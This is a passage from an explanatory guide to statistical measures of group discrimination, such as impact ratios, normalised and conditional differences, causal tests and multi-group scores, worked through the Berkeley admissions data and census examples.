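The difference and the ratio can also move in opposite directions over time. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, give the example of infant deaths in the United States. The gap between Black and white babies fell from 17.1 deaths per 1,000 births in 1950 to 9.1 in 1988, but the Black rate went from 64% to 107% above the white rate. They show that if both rates fall, the ratio rises whenever the gap shrinks by a smaller percentage than the lower rate does. Here the gap shrank by 47% and the white rate fell by about two-thirds.

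They also calculated how often the difference and the ratio move in the same direction if both groups' rates rise by random amounts. The two measures agree 97% of the time with starting rates of 20% and 19%, but only half the time with starting rates of 20% and 0.1%. They recommend looking at both measures.

### Acceptances or rejections

The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Berkeley admitted women at 0.68 times the men's rate and rejected them at 1.26 times the men's rate, so an analyst could truthfully report that women were 32% less likely to be admitted or 26% more likely to be rejected. The difference is 14.2 points either way, and the odds ratio changes to its reciprocal, from 1.84 to 0.54.

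The choice of which outcome to count matters most for trends. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) describes how mammography rates among US women over 40 rose between 1990 and 1998, from 52.7% to 68.0% for white women and from 45.2% to 60.2% for Hispanic women. The white-to-Hispanic ratio for having a mammogram narrowed from 1.17 to 1.13, but the Hispanic-to-white ratio for not having one widened from 1.16 to 1.24. The US National Center for Health Statistics responded to this kind of conflict by recommending that everyone count the adverse outcome. That makes reports consistent, but it doesn't show that the adverse outcome is the right one to count.

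*Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) shows that if the ratios for the favourable and unfavourable outcomes agree on which of two datasets has the wider gap, the difference and the odds ratio will agree with them. For example, Berkeley's campus-wide figures give an impact ratio of 0.78 and a rejection ratio of 1.17. Both are closer to 1 than the figures for the six departments, so the campus gap is narrower on all four measures. The two ratios disagree for the scholarship and the visa office. Women's refusal rate is 1.01 times men's for the scholarship and 2.8 times for the visas, which makes the visa gap wider, while the impact ratio makes the scholarship gap wider.

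### A simulation with known discrimination

It is hard to say which measure is best on real data because nobody knows the true amount of discrimination. Žliobaitė therefore made artificial data in which she had set the amount herself:

1. She gave 10,000 people random scores and assigned them to two groups at random, so there was no discrimination.
2. She picked a share d of these people at random and reassigned their groups, so that the highest scores among them went to the advantaged group and the lowest to the disadvantaged group.
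3. She gave the favourable outcome to the top scorers, as many as a chosen favourable rate required.

The known discrimination, d, ranges from 0% (none) to 100% (complete sorting by group). The experiment varied d, the disadvantaged group's share and the rate of favourable outcomes, and averaged the results for each combination over 100 runs. A good measure should track d regardless of the other two settings.

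The normalised difference tracked d, the level of discrimination in the data. The plain difference followed the same trend but depended heavily on how balanced the data were. In the worst case, the disadvantaged group made up 90% of the people and 90% of all outcomes were favourable. The difference and mutual information were then both close to zero, even with d near 100%. The gap in such data cannot exceed 11 points, because even when all of the advantaged group succeed, so do 89% of the disadvantaged group.

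The ratios did worse. They were sensitive to both kinds of imbalance, though elift less so, and exaggerated when favourable outcomes were rare. At a favourable rate of 10%, with 90% of people in the disadvantaged group, setting d to 10% produces expected rates of 19% and 9%. The impact ratio is then 0.47, which looks severe. Ratios are also asymmetric. Halving a group's chance moves the ratio from 1 to 0.5, while doubling it moves the ratio to 2. (Taking logarithms would fix that, at the price of a less readable number.)

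Žliobaitė generally recommends the normalised difference, or the plain difference if both groups and outcomes are well balanced. She advises against ratios because they are hard to interpret and can easily mislead.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the normalised difference than it looks. The sorted people have the largest possible gap and the rest have none, so the overall gap is d times the largest possible gap, and dividing by the largest possible gap must give d. The simulation therefore shows only that the measure recovers d when discrimination is defined this way. Whatever d was, a group with a 9% chance still has less than half the chance of a group with 19%.

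### Discrimination as a handicap

Scanlan, a lawyer, starts from a different model, in which applicants' scores follow a normal curve in each group and the disadvantaged group's average is half a standard deviation lower. Four employers hire from these groups and differ only in the minimum score they require. The normalised difference below is an addition to his figures and assumes equally large groups.

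| Employer | Hire rates | Difference | Impact ratio | Rejection ratio | Odds ratio | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0%, 9.0% | 11.0 points | 0.45 | 1.14 | 2.53 | 0.38 |
| B | 40.0%, 22.6% | 17.4 points | 0.56 | 1.29 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| C | 70.0%, 51.0% | 19.0 points | 0.73 | 1.63 | 2.24 | 0.24 |
| D | 80.0%, 63.4% | 16.6 points | 0.79 | 1.83 | 2.31 | 0.29 |

Employer A looks worst by the impact ratio, the odds ratio and the normalised difference. Employer C looks worst by the difference, and D by the rejection ratio. Scanlan objects that there can be only one truth about which employer is most biased. Here the handicap is identical at all four employers, so the normalised difference, which was stable in Žliobaitė's simulation, is not stable under this model.

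His remedy is to work backwards from the two rates to the distance between the curves. With Φ⁻¹ as the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve, Berkeley gives

Φ⁻¹(0.445) − Φ⁻¹(0.304) = −0.138 − (−0.514) = 0.38 standard deviations

Scanlan admits the method is inexact, since nobody can usually check that the curves are normal. It also assumes one cutoff for everybody, and Berkeley had at least six. His argument is convincing if the aim is to measure how strong the underlying bias is, but much less so if the aim is to count how many people missed out. By that count C is worse than A, because the gap is 19 people in every hundred in C and 11 in A.

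### The case for ratios

Ratios are most useful when few people receive the benefit. The difference between two rates cannot exceed the higher rate, so it is always small when both rates are low. If a fellowship goes to 1% of men and no women, the difference is one percentage point. A test that allows a gap of one point or more would pass the fellowship, even though its impact ratio is 0.

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) argues for ratios over differences when comparing a model's errors and other costs between groups, and the argument also applies to benefits. A one-point gap between 51% and 50% is a ratio of 1.02, but between 2% and 1% it is a ratio of 2. Than notes that epidemiologists already measure disproportionate harm as a ratio (relative risk). He also notes that if both groups improve but one improves proportionally less, the difference may shrink while the ratio gets worse, as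 happened with infant deaths.

The other reason to use a ratio is regulatory. US employers need the impact ratio, whatever its statistical faults, to assess a selection procedure under federal guidance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) follows that guidance in studying data from pymetrics, a company that sells hiring tests. The tests selected 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the guidance's 80% threshold, and the difference is 5.8 percentage points.

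Than concedes that a ratio can mean very little when both rates are tiny, because trivial fluctuations dominate it. His solution is to put a floor under the denominator:

ratio = higher rate / max(lower rate, c)

If c is 1%, the ninefold ratio in the face study becomes 0.9 / 1 = 0.9, which no longer looks alarming. Choosing c means judging which rates are too small to matter, and 0.9% may not be too small when the error is deadly.

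### Outcomes with more than two values

An interest rate or a salary has no single favourable rate. Suppose a bank charges its borrowers one of four interest rates:

| Interest rate | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 10% |
| 3% | 30% | 20% |
| 4% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% |

The difference in averages still works. The advantaged group pays 3.0% interest on average and the disadvantaged group pays 4.0%, a gap of one percentage point.

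The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random member of the advantaged group did better than a random member of the disadvantaged group, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.65 + 0.20 / 2 = 0.75. With a yes-or-no outcome it reduces to 0.5 + (p_a − p_d) / 2, which is 0.57 for Berkeley, so it adds nothing there to the plain difference. Comparing every pair is slow on a large dataset. The shortcut is to rank everyone from worst outcome to best, giving tied people their average rank, and add up the advantaged group's ranks to get R_a:

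AUC = [ R_a − n_a(n_a + 1) / 2 ] / (n_a × n_d)

The version printed in Žliobaitė's survey leaves out the division by n_a × n_d, and without it the result is not a probability.

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences. For the bank, it is (30 + 10 + 10 + 30) / 2 = 40 points, meaning that 40% of one group would need a different interest rate for the two distributions to match. The differences must be between shares. The example in AWS's *Total Variation Distance (TVD)* subtracts counts of people, which for Berkeley would give 428 instead of 0.142.

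The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, in its usual form, is the largest gap at any cut-off. For the bank, that gap is at "3% or less", where the shares are 70% and 30%, again 40 points apart. *Common fairness metrics*, a manual page for the open-source Python toolkit Fairlearn, defines parity for numeric predictions as the groups having equal shares above every possible cut-off. The usual form of the distance fits that definition. AWS's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS)* instead uses the largest gap in any single category, which for the bank is 30 points. The page's example has three outcomes (rejected, waitlisted and accepted) and gives 0.5. With three outcomes, AWS's version always equals the total variation distance, so the example doesn't show how those two measures differ.

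None of these distances measures how much worse off someone is. If everyone in the advantaged group paid 2% and everyone in the disadvantaged group paid 3%, AUC, total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov would all be at their maximum of 1. If the disadvantaged group paid 5% instead, all three would still be 1, but the difference in averages would rise from one percentage point to three. Total variation also ignores which outcomes are better, so it does not show which group came off worse.

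### Choosing a form

The kind of outcome narrows the choice of measure a good deal, though none is best in every case. The 10% and 90% marks below are rough guides.

| Situation | Measure to lead with | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Rare favourable outcomes (both rates below about 10%) | Impact ratio | The number of people behind each rate |
| Common favourable outcomes (both rates above about 90%) | Statistical parity difference | The ratio of unfavourable rates, because refusal is now the rare event |
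| Rates in between | Statistical parity difference | The impact ratio, if a regulator will read the result |
| Comparison of datasets with different favourable rates or group sizes | Normalised difference | The plain difference, and a check that the two ratios agree |
| Numeric outcomes | Difference in averages, in the original units | AUC, or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance if a particular cut-off matters |

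In every case it is worth printing the four counts as well, since a reader who prefers another measure can then calculate it.

Berkeley's rates are in the middle range and its groups are reasonably balanced, so the plain difference of 14.2 points summarises the six departments well. We can compare them with the whole campus using the normalised difference, which is 0.22 in the six departments and 0.16 across the campus.

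## Measuring the gap that remains after legitimate factors

The 14.2-point gap between men and women is calculated across all 4,526 applicants together. Department A admitted 64% of its applicants and Department F only 6%, so part of the gap may come from where people applied. Conditional measures hold such a factor fixed and measure the gap that remains. How well they measure discrimination depends on whether the factor should count as legitimate, and most of the disagreement is about that.

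### Equal rates within each department

With department as the legitimate factor, conditional statistical parity requires the same admission rate for men and women in each of the six departments.

| Department | Admission rate, everyone | Men's rate minus women's | Share of all men who applied here | Share of all women who applied here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.4% | −20.3 points | 30.7% | 5.9% |
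| B | 63.2% | −5.0 | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| C | 35.1% | +2.9 | 12.1% | 32.3% |
| D | 34.0% | −1.8 | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| E | 25.2% | +3.8 | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| F | 6.4% | −1.1 | 13.9% | 18.6% |

No department meets the condition exactly. Women had the higher rate in A, B, D and F, and men in C and E. Only the gap in Department A is large.

### Why the overall gap favours men

A group's overall rate is an average of its departmental rates, weighted by where its members applied:

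overall rate = Σ (share of the group applying to department i) × (the group's rate in department i)

The weights differ greatly between the sexes. About 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. The other 93% of women applied to departments that admitted about a third of their applicants or fewer. If women had spread their applications as the men did and kept their own admission rate in each department, 51.6% of them would have been admitted, compared with 44.5% of the men.

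Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can also hide discrimination. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), imagine a university with two programmes, medicine and computer science. Applicants' test scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100. The university adds 10 points for computer science and subtracts 10 for medicine, because medicine is more competitive. It then adds 5 points for men, subtracts 5 for women, and admits everyone who ends up above 70. Medicine therefore admits 25% of men and 15% of women, and computer science admits 45% of men and 35% of women.

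Women's admission rate is 10 points lower than men's in both programmes. Yet if 90% of the men and only 10% of the women apply to medicine, the university admits 27% of the men and 33% of the women overall. An auditor who looked only at the overall rates would conclude that the university favoured women.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

The same three researchers give a way to divide an overall gap into a part that a legitimate factor explains and a part that it does not. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, give the fuller treatment. The calculation has four steps:

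1. In each stratum, take the simple average of the two groups' favourable rates. This stands for the rate that the stratum would have had without discrimination.
2. In each stratum, subtract the share of the disadvantaged group that falls there from the share of the advantaged group that does.
3. Multiply the two results and add up the products over all strata. The sum is the explained difference.
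4. Subtract the explained difference from the statistical parity difference. The remainder is the unexplained difference.

In symbols, with a for the advantaged group, d for the disadvantaged group and r for a favourable rate:

explained = Σ [P(i | a) − P(i | d)] × (r_a,i + r_d,i) / 2

In the imaginary university, suppose that 80% of the women and 20% of the men apply to medicine. The university admits 41% of the men and 19% of the women, a gap of 22 points. The average admission rates are 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science, so the explained difference is (0.2 − 0.8) × 20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40 = 12 points. The remaining 10 points equal the handicap that women face in each programme.

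For Berkeley the steps give:

| Department | Average of the two rates | Men's share minus women's share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.2% | +24.8 points | +17.9 |
| B | 65.5% | +19.4 | +12.7 |
| C | 35.5% | −20.2 | −7.2 |
| D | 34.0% | −4.9 | −1.7 |
| E | 25.8% | −14.3 | −3.7 |
| F | 6.5% | −4.7 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | +17.8 |

(The total comes from unrounded figures.) The raw gap is 14.2 points and the explained difference is 17.8, so the unexplained difference is −3.6. Department explains more than the whole gap, and women are 3.6 points ahead after adjusting for it.

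A little algebra shows where the −3.6 comes from. The unexplained difference equals

Σ [P(i | a) + P(i | d)] / 2 × (r_a,i − r_d,i)

which is the average of the departmental gaps, with each department weighted by its average share of the two groups' applications. Department A contributes −3.7 points and the other five together contribute +0.1. The result is therefore almost entirely a fact about one department, to which 108 women applied.

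### Which rate would have been fair?

Nobody knows what rate each department would have had without discrimination, and the simple average in step 1 is only one possible guess. The answer for Berkeley depends on it quite heavily:

| Rate taken as fair in each department | Explained difference | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|
| Men's rate | 14.3 points | −0.1 points |
| Rate for all applicants | 15.6 | −1.4 |
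| Average of men's and women's rates | 17.8 | −3.6 |
| Women's rate | 21.3 | −7.1 |

The top row compares the 557 women admitted with the 555 who would have got in if every department had admitted women at its men's rate. The bottom row compares the 1,198 men admitted with the 1,389 who would have got in if every department had admitted men at its women's rate. Most of the difference in the bottom row comes from Department A, where 825 men applied.

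Žliobaitė and colleagues justify using the average with a model of how discrimination works. In the model, a biased committee accepts some men who would otherwise fall below the threshold and rejects roughly the same fraction of women who would otherwise pass it, so the fair rate lies halfway between the men's and women's rates. They reject the rate for all applicants because it makes a programme look more selective when most of its applicants are women. In their imaginary university, that rate would be 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, and using it would reduce the unexplained difference from 10 points to 6.4, although the handicap would be the same.

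That argument is persuasive when anyone above a threshold can be accepted, as with most loans, but university places are limited. An average rate of 72.2% in Department A would mean 674 admissions, 73 more than the department made. The researchers accept that for university admissions it may be more reasonable to hold the number of places fixed, as the rate for all applicants does. For Berkeley it seems best to quote the range across the four versions, none of which leaves men ahead.

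### What the method found in census data

Žliobaitė and colleagues also tried the method on two real datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. One was a sample of 15,696 people from the Adult census records, and the other covered 60,420 people from the Dutch census of 2001, with a high-income profession as the favourable outcome. They treated each of the other columns in turn as the only legitimate factor and recalculated the unexplained difference.

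In Adult, race explained none of the gap between men and women, as expected, because about the same share of each race is female. Age and weekly working hours explained some of it. Men worked 42.4 hours a week on average and women 36.4. But men's average income was $30,400 and women's $10,900, so men earned 2.8 times as much for about 16% more hours.

The "relationship" column, whose values include "husband" and "wife", explained a large part of the gap. Accepting it as a legitimate factor comes close to using sex to explain the effect of sex. The researchers say that lawyers must decide whether it is acceptable, though they plainly doubt that it is. In the Dutch data the factors mattered much less, and the main ones were education, age and economic activity.

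They then trained decision trees on the data to see how the unexplained difference changed. Deleting the sex column did not remove the difference from the predictions, because the trees reproduced it through related columns, especially in Adult. Older correction methods, which force equal overall rates, overcorrected. With marital status as the legitimate factor in Adult, they left an unexplained difference against men. Correcting the data separately within each stratum brought the unexplained difference close to zero in Adult for nearly every factor, but worked less well on the Dutch census. The trees' accuracy fell by at most 5%. Some fall was inevitable, because accuracy was measured against the original records, which include the discrimination.

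### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues recommend a different statistic as a common baseline for European discrimination cases. It compares the make-up of the people refused with the make-up of the people accepted. For each stratum:

demographic disparity = (disadvantaged group's share of those refused) − (disadvantaged group's share of those accepted)

A positive demographic disparity means the group makes up a larger share of those rejected than of those accepted. Women were 46.1% of those rejected by the six Berkeley departments and 31.7% of those admitted, so the overall disparity is 0.144.

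Conditional demographic disparity averages the strata, weighting each by its number of people n_i:

CDD = (1/n) Σ n_i × (demographic disparity in stratum i)

This is the formula in AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)*, which applies it to a model's predictions and notes that the formula for recorded outcomes is the same. The disparities for departments A to F are −0.091, −0.009, +0.029, −0.020, +0.045 and −0.047. Their weighted average is −0.019, so, averaged across departments, women are slightly over-represented among the people admitted.

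Wachter and colleagues present the same result as women's shares of admitted and rejected applicants. After weighting by department, these are 41.4% and 39.4%. Their article gives 42% and 40% because its table lists 313 admitted men in Department B instead of 353, but this error does not affect the conclusion.

They prefer figures like these to a significance test because judges can see how large the disparity is. They leave it to the courts to choose the factors and decide how much disparity is too much.

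The measure has a quirk that can mislead someone who compares strata. Demographic disparity is the gap in favourable rates multiplied by

w(1 − w) / [p(1 − p)]

where w is the disadvantaged group's share of the stratum and p is the stratum's favourable rate. For the six departments together the multiplier happens to be 1.02, which is why 0.144 is so close to the 14.2-point gap. It is 0.45 in Department A and 4.1 in Department F, where few people got in and the sexes applied in nearly equal numbers. A one-point gap in F therefore counts about nine times as much as a one-point gap in A. This is why the conditional figure is only −0.019, although women led by 20 points in a department with a fifth of all applicants. It makes sense to print the rates in each stratum next to it.

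### When there are many factors

Berkeley's table has one candidate factor, but a lender may want to allow for income, debts, job history and many others. Making a stratum for every combination soon fails, because hardly any two people have the same values for every factor. In the extreme case everyone is alone in a stratum, so there is nobody to compare them with and the unexplained difference disappears.

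Žliobaitė and colleagues group similar people with a clustering algorithm and treat each cluster as a stratum. On the Adult dataset they used between 5 and 16 clusters. Before clustering they removed sex, income, relationship, marital status and occupation, so that the clusters wouldn't just reproduce the split between men and women. But many employers would call occupation a legitimate factor, so removing it partly prejudges how large a gap remains after legitimate factors.

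Propensity scores are another way to reduce many factors to one. In the version Žliobaitė describes, the analyst fits a logistic regression that predicts the protected attribute from the other columns, divides people into five ranges by their predicted probability, and measures the gap within each range. People in the same range are about equally likely to belong to the disadvantaged group, based on the rest of their records.

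At Berkeley the predicted probability that an applicant is a woman is just the share of women among the department's applicants:

| Range of probability | Departments | Men's rate | Women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | A, B | 62.5% | 79.7% |
| 40–60% | D, F | 20.3% | 21.6% |
| 60–80% | C, E | 33.5% | 30.0% |

The other two ranges are empty. D and F are grouped together although D admits a third of its applicants and F only 6%. This does little harm because women are 47% of the applicants in D and 48% in F, so the difference in selectivity affects both sexes almost equally. With these three strata, the four-step method gives an unexplained difference of −4.3 points, not far from the −3.6 for the six departments.

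Regression can also adjust for numeric factors. The analyst predicts the outcome from the protected attribute and the legitimate factors, and reads the remaining gap from the protected attribute's coefficient. In a linear regression on the Berkeley data with department included, men's admission rate is 1.8 percentage points lower than women's. In a logistic regression, adding department changes the men's coefficient from 0.61 to −0.10, so the odds ratio drops from 1.84 to 0.90.

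A regression of this form assumes that the gap is the same in every stratum. That assumption fails for the Berkeley data, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's in Department A and 4 points lower in Department E. When the gaps vary, a linear regression still produces a weighted average of them, but it gives the most weight to departments with many applicants of both sexes. Department A gets 11% of the weight and Department C gets 25%, which is why the women's lead is smaller than in the other methods.

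One ratio in Žliobaitė's survey, called belift, treats every column that correlates with the protected attribute as suspect. If women tend to apply to the more competitive programme, it counts the whole effect of the difference between the programmes as discrimination. In a simplified form, the measure for women in Department F would be their 7.0% admission rate divided by the overall 38.8%, or 0.18, which is very low. Men in the same department would score even lower, at 0.15. Belift suits an analyst who thinks no column correlated with the protected attribute can be a legitimate reason for a difference in outcomes, but it can't allow for legitimate factors among those columns, as conditional measures do.

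### Choosing the factors

All these methods take the list of legitimate factors as given. Žliobaitė and colleagues state this as an assumption, and *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (Kamiran and Žliobaitė, 2013) leaves the list to the law or to experts in the field. A formula can't supply this list, because a factor's correlation with the outcome doesn't show whether the factor should have affected it.

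A list of legitimate factors can leave out a relevant factor or include an irrelevant one. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting errors omitted-variable bias and included-variable bias, respectively. Ignoring department in the Berkeley admissions data would cause omitted-variable bias if department is relevant.

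An invented example illustrates the opposite error. A firm hires 50% of tall applicants and 10% of short ones for a desk job. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women who apply are tall, it hires 42% of the men and 18% of the women. The firm hires men and women of the same height group at equal rates, so an analyst who controls for height finds that it explains the entire 24-point gap. But height has nothing to do with the job, so the firm's preference for tall applicants indirectly favors men.

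The hard cases are factors that are relevant to a decision but also carry discrimination from elsewhere. For example, mortgage lenders can use a postcode to judge property prices, but it may also stand in for race, as it did in redlining. Adjusting for postcode would hide redlining, while ignoring it would count real differences in property values as discrimination. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) separates the direct effect of the protected attribute on a decision from induced discrimination, which is a change in the influence of other features because of their association with the protected attribute. On this view, a postcode may have some influence on a loan decision, but any extra influence it gains from its link with race is discrimination.

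Berkeley's departments pose a similar problem. Wachter and colleagues give English as an example of a competitive department that women were more likely to apply to, and engineering as a more lenient one. If the number of places in each department reflected the cost of teaching or the demand for graduates, department is a reasonable factor to control for. But if the university had expanded the fields that men preferred because men preferred them, a measure that controlled for department would leave out discrimination that an auditor should find.

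Wachter and colleagues warn that people could game the detection of discrimination by choosing a convenient fairness metric. A decision-maker could do so just as well by choosing a convenient list of legitimate factors. The firm in the height example could declare height a requirement and pass a conditional test without changing any of its decisions. An analyst should therefore fix the list before seeing the results, and preferably someone other than the decision-maker should draw it up.

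Jung and colleagues propose a procedure that needs less argument over individual factors:

1. Use all the recorded characteristics to estimate how useful each possible decision would be. For a lender this might be the expected profit or loss from approving an application.
2. Compare the groups after controlling for that estimate alone.
3. Calculate how far the result could change if some unrecorded factor also mattered.

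An irrelevant characteristic such as height does no harm here, because it doesn't help predict anything the decision-maker legitimately cares about. The researchers applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that the traditional tests can give misleading results. The method's main weakness is that the estimate in its first step needs a reliable record of outcomes. The Berkeley data have no such record because they stop at the admission decision.

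The third step is possible even at Berkeley. Suppose Department A ignored sex and admitted 90% of well-prepared applicants and 40% of the rest. It would have produced the rates in the table if 85% of its female applicants and 44% of its male applicants were well prepared. Someone who knows the field can judge whether a difference in preparation of that size is plausible. If it is, the women's 20-point lead in Department A is not evidence that the department favoured them.

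Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for unjustified proxies in individual decisions by AI systems. Their method uses background knowledge to identify which features act as proxies for a protected attribute, and contrasts these with "aptitude", a property relevant to the task. It can help an analyst with many columns, but people still have to decide what counts as aptitude.

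### A causal test

Causal diagrams make it easier to see the consequences of choosing which characteristics count as legitimate. The analyst draws each characteristic as a point and an arrow from each cause to its effect, then marks the characteristics that may legitimately influence the outcome. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) calls these admissible, and they can include characteristics that the protected attribute affects. Any chain of arrows from the protected attribute to the outcome that doesn't pass through at least one admissible characteristic is a route for discrimination.

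One example is hiring for manual labour. Physical strength is admissible, so it is acceptable for men to get more of the jobs because they are stronger on average. If men get more of the jobs than equally strong women, another chain leads from sex to hiring without passing through strength, and the data fail the test.

The formal condition uses the idea of an intervention, written do(), which means setting a characteristic to a value from outside and leaving everything else to follow. Let S be the protected attribute, O the outcome and K any set of characteristics that includes all the admissible ones. Then the condition is

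P(O | do(S = s₀), do(K = k)) = P(O | do(S = s₁), do(K = k))

for every such K and every value k. Changing someone's sex must make no difference once the admissible characteristics are fixed.

At Berkeley, an arrow straight from sex to admission would fail the test. If department is admissible, the chain from sex through department to admission passes. So does a longer chain in which schools steer girls away from mathematics, limiting the departments they can apply to and so affecting their chances. Marking department as admissible therefore means accepting every influence on the choice of department, including unjust ones. An analyst who objects to the steering has to treat department as inadmissible, at least in part, and the resulting gap then counts as unfair under the test.

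The causal view also explains the spread in the table of fair rates. Suppose that no unrecorded factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. If the committees had believed every woman was a man, without any change in where she applied, the women's admission rate would have fallen by 0.1 percentage points. If they had believed every man was a woman, the men's rate would have risen by 7.1 points. Causal researchers call both changes natural direct effects, and they differ because men and women applied to different departments. Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis applies to both numbers, since something like preparation may influence both where people apply and whether they are admitted.

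*New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects* (Shingaki and Kuroki, 2024) builds on these effects because most measures can't be read as a proportion. In the Berkeley admissions data, for example, department "explains" 125% of the gap. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim) develops a more general causal framework.

CausalPre repairs data before model training. Earlier methods needed the full causal diagram, which is seldom available, or enforced independence conditions that could distort the data badly. CausalPre infers the acceptable relationships from the data after the analyst sorts the columns into protected, admissible, inadmissible and other. The researchers checked the results with a score that averages the odds ratios from the admissible strata. On a US census dataset of 196,130 records and 28 attributes, given the analyst's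 classification, the repair cut this score by between 59% and 77%, depending on the type of model, and predictive performance fell by less than 0.7%.

A drawback of their score is that it gives small strata as much weight as large ones. In Berkeley's recorded decisions, the ratio of women's odds of admission to men's averages 1.35 over the six departments. Department B, with 25 women, counts as much in that average as Department C, with 593.

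### Reporting more than one set of factors

Reasonable people will disagree about which factors are legitimate, so it is better to publish the gap under several lists of factors than to defend one. The analyst can start with no factors, add those that nearly everyone accepts, and then add the disputed ones one at a time. For Adult, an analyst might begin with the raw gap, add age and weekly hours, then occupation, and show the result with "relationship" only as a warning. Disputes over factors that barely change the gap don't matter for that dataset, so readers can focus on the factors that change it a lot.

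For Berkeley the list is short:

| Legitimate factors | Men's lead | What the analyst has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 points | Applicants were equally deserving whatever department they chose |
| Department | −3.6 points (from −0.1 to −7.1, depending on the fair rate) | The choice of department was free, and the university had good reasons for the number of places in each |

The rates and numbers of applicants in each stratum belong in the same report. Without them, a reader could not tell that the −3.6 depends on Department A, or that men led only in Departments C and E, which together received more than half of the women's applications.

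## Handling several groups and several protected attributes

The Berkeley extract records only men and women, so every formula so far has measured one gap. A table that records six ethnic groups has fifteen gaps between pairs of groups, and adding a column for age or disability multiplies the number of groups. The analyst must decide which groups to compare and how to combine the results into one score.

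### Missing groups

If a table contains only one group, Duong and Conrad allow a score of 0 as an alternative to using an outside standard, reasoning that the data show no difference from any other group.

Zero is a risky default score because readers will take it to mean that the data shows no discrimination. *Trusting Fair Data* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) illustrates this with four people in three groups. The first two groups have one member each, and both succeeded. The third has two members, one of whom succeeded, so the largest gap in success rates is 0.5. Deleting the third group lowers the score to 0.

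One remedy for missing groups is to give any dataset that lacks one a score slightly above 1, the largest possible gap. That doesn't stop someone from deleting only the person who was refused, which also brings the score to 0 but leaves every group in the table. It helps to list the missing groups and the number of deleted rows next to the score.

### Which groups to compare

Žliobaitė lists three ways to compare k groups. With two groups, they all give the same gap, which is 14.2 points for Berkeley. They would differ if departments A to F were instead six ethnic groups with the same numbers of applicants and admissions. The groups' admission rates would be 64.4%, 63.2%, 35.1%, 34.0%, 25.2% and 6.4%.

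| Comparison | Number of gaps | For A to F | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | k(k − 1)/2 | 15 | 58.0 points (A and F) |
| Each group against everyone else | k | 6 | 38.4 points (F) |
| Each group against a reference group | k − 1 | 5 | 58.0 points (F), with A as the reference |

Comparing every pair leaves nothing out, but the list soon becomes unreadable. With 48 groups there are 1,128 pairs.

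Comparing each group with everyone else makes groups in the middle look better treated than they are. Group C trails the rest by only 4.6 points because the rest includes A and B, which did far better, and F, which did far worse. C is 29 points behind A and 29 ahead of F. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to merging outcomes, such as comparing one credit tier with all the others combined.

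The gaps measured against a reference group depend on which group is chosen. Žliobaitė notes that analysts typically use the most favoured group, which is A here. If they used C, no group would differ from it by more than 29.3 points, although A and F are 58 points apart.

### Combining the gaps into one score

The usual score is the maximum, the largest gap between any two groups. It is easy to explain and to calculate, as the highest rate minus the lowest. Žliobaitė recommends it based on conversations with legal experts, but doesn't report their reasons. One plausible reason is that a person who complains of discrimination isn't helped by learning that other groups were treated alike.

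Grazioso and colleagues defend the maximum with Rawls's idea that a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the worst-off group. The maximum only loosely fits this idea, because rejecting more people from group A would shrink it without admitting anyone from group F.

The maximum also ignores every group between the two extremes. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sets of four groups in which the lowest rate is always 10% and the highest is always 90%. The table shows three such patterns.

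| Rates of the four groups | Largest gap | Sum of the six gaps | Pairs more than 20 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 80 points | 240 points | 3 of 6 |
| 90%, 63%, 37%, 10% | 80 | 266 | 6 of 6 |
| 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 80 | 320 | 4 of 6 |

The three patterns are equally unfair when measured by the maximum gap. The last is worst when measured by the sum of the gaps, and the middle one is worst when measured by the number of large gaps. The first pattern shuts out one group, but the sum makes that look mild because the other three groups are equal.

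Another drawback of sums is that they grow with the number of groups. For groups A to F, the fifteen pairwise gaps add up to 405 points, which is hard to interpret. Dividing by the number of pairs gives an average gap of 27.0 points, which an analyst can compare across datasets.

Žliobaitė's alternative to the maximum is a sum of the gaps weighted by group size. When each group is compared with everyone else, the weighted sum for A to F is 20.3 points. It describes a typical person's situation better than the maximum does, and a few odd records in a tiny group can't dominate it. But a group that has 1% of the people and trails everyone else by 50 points adds only half a point.

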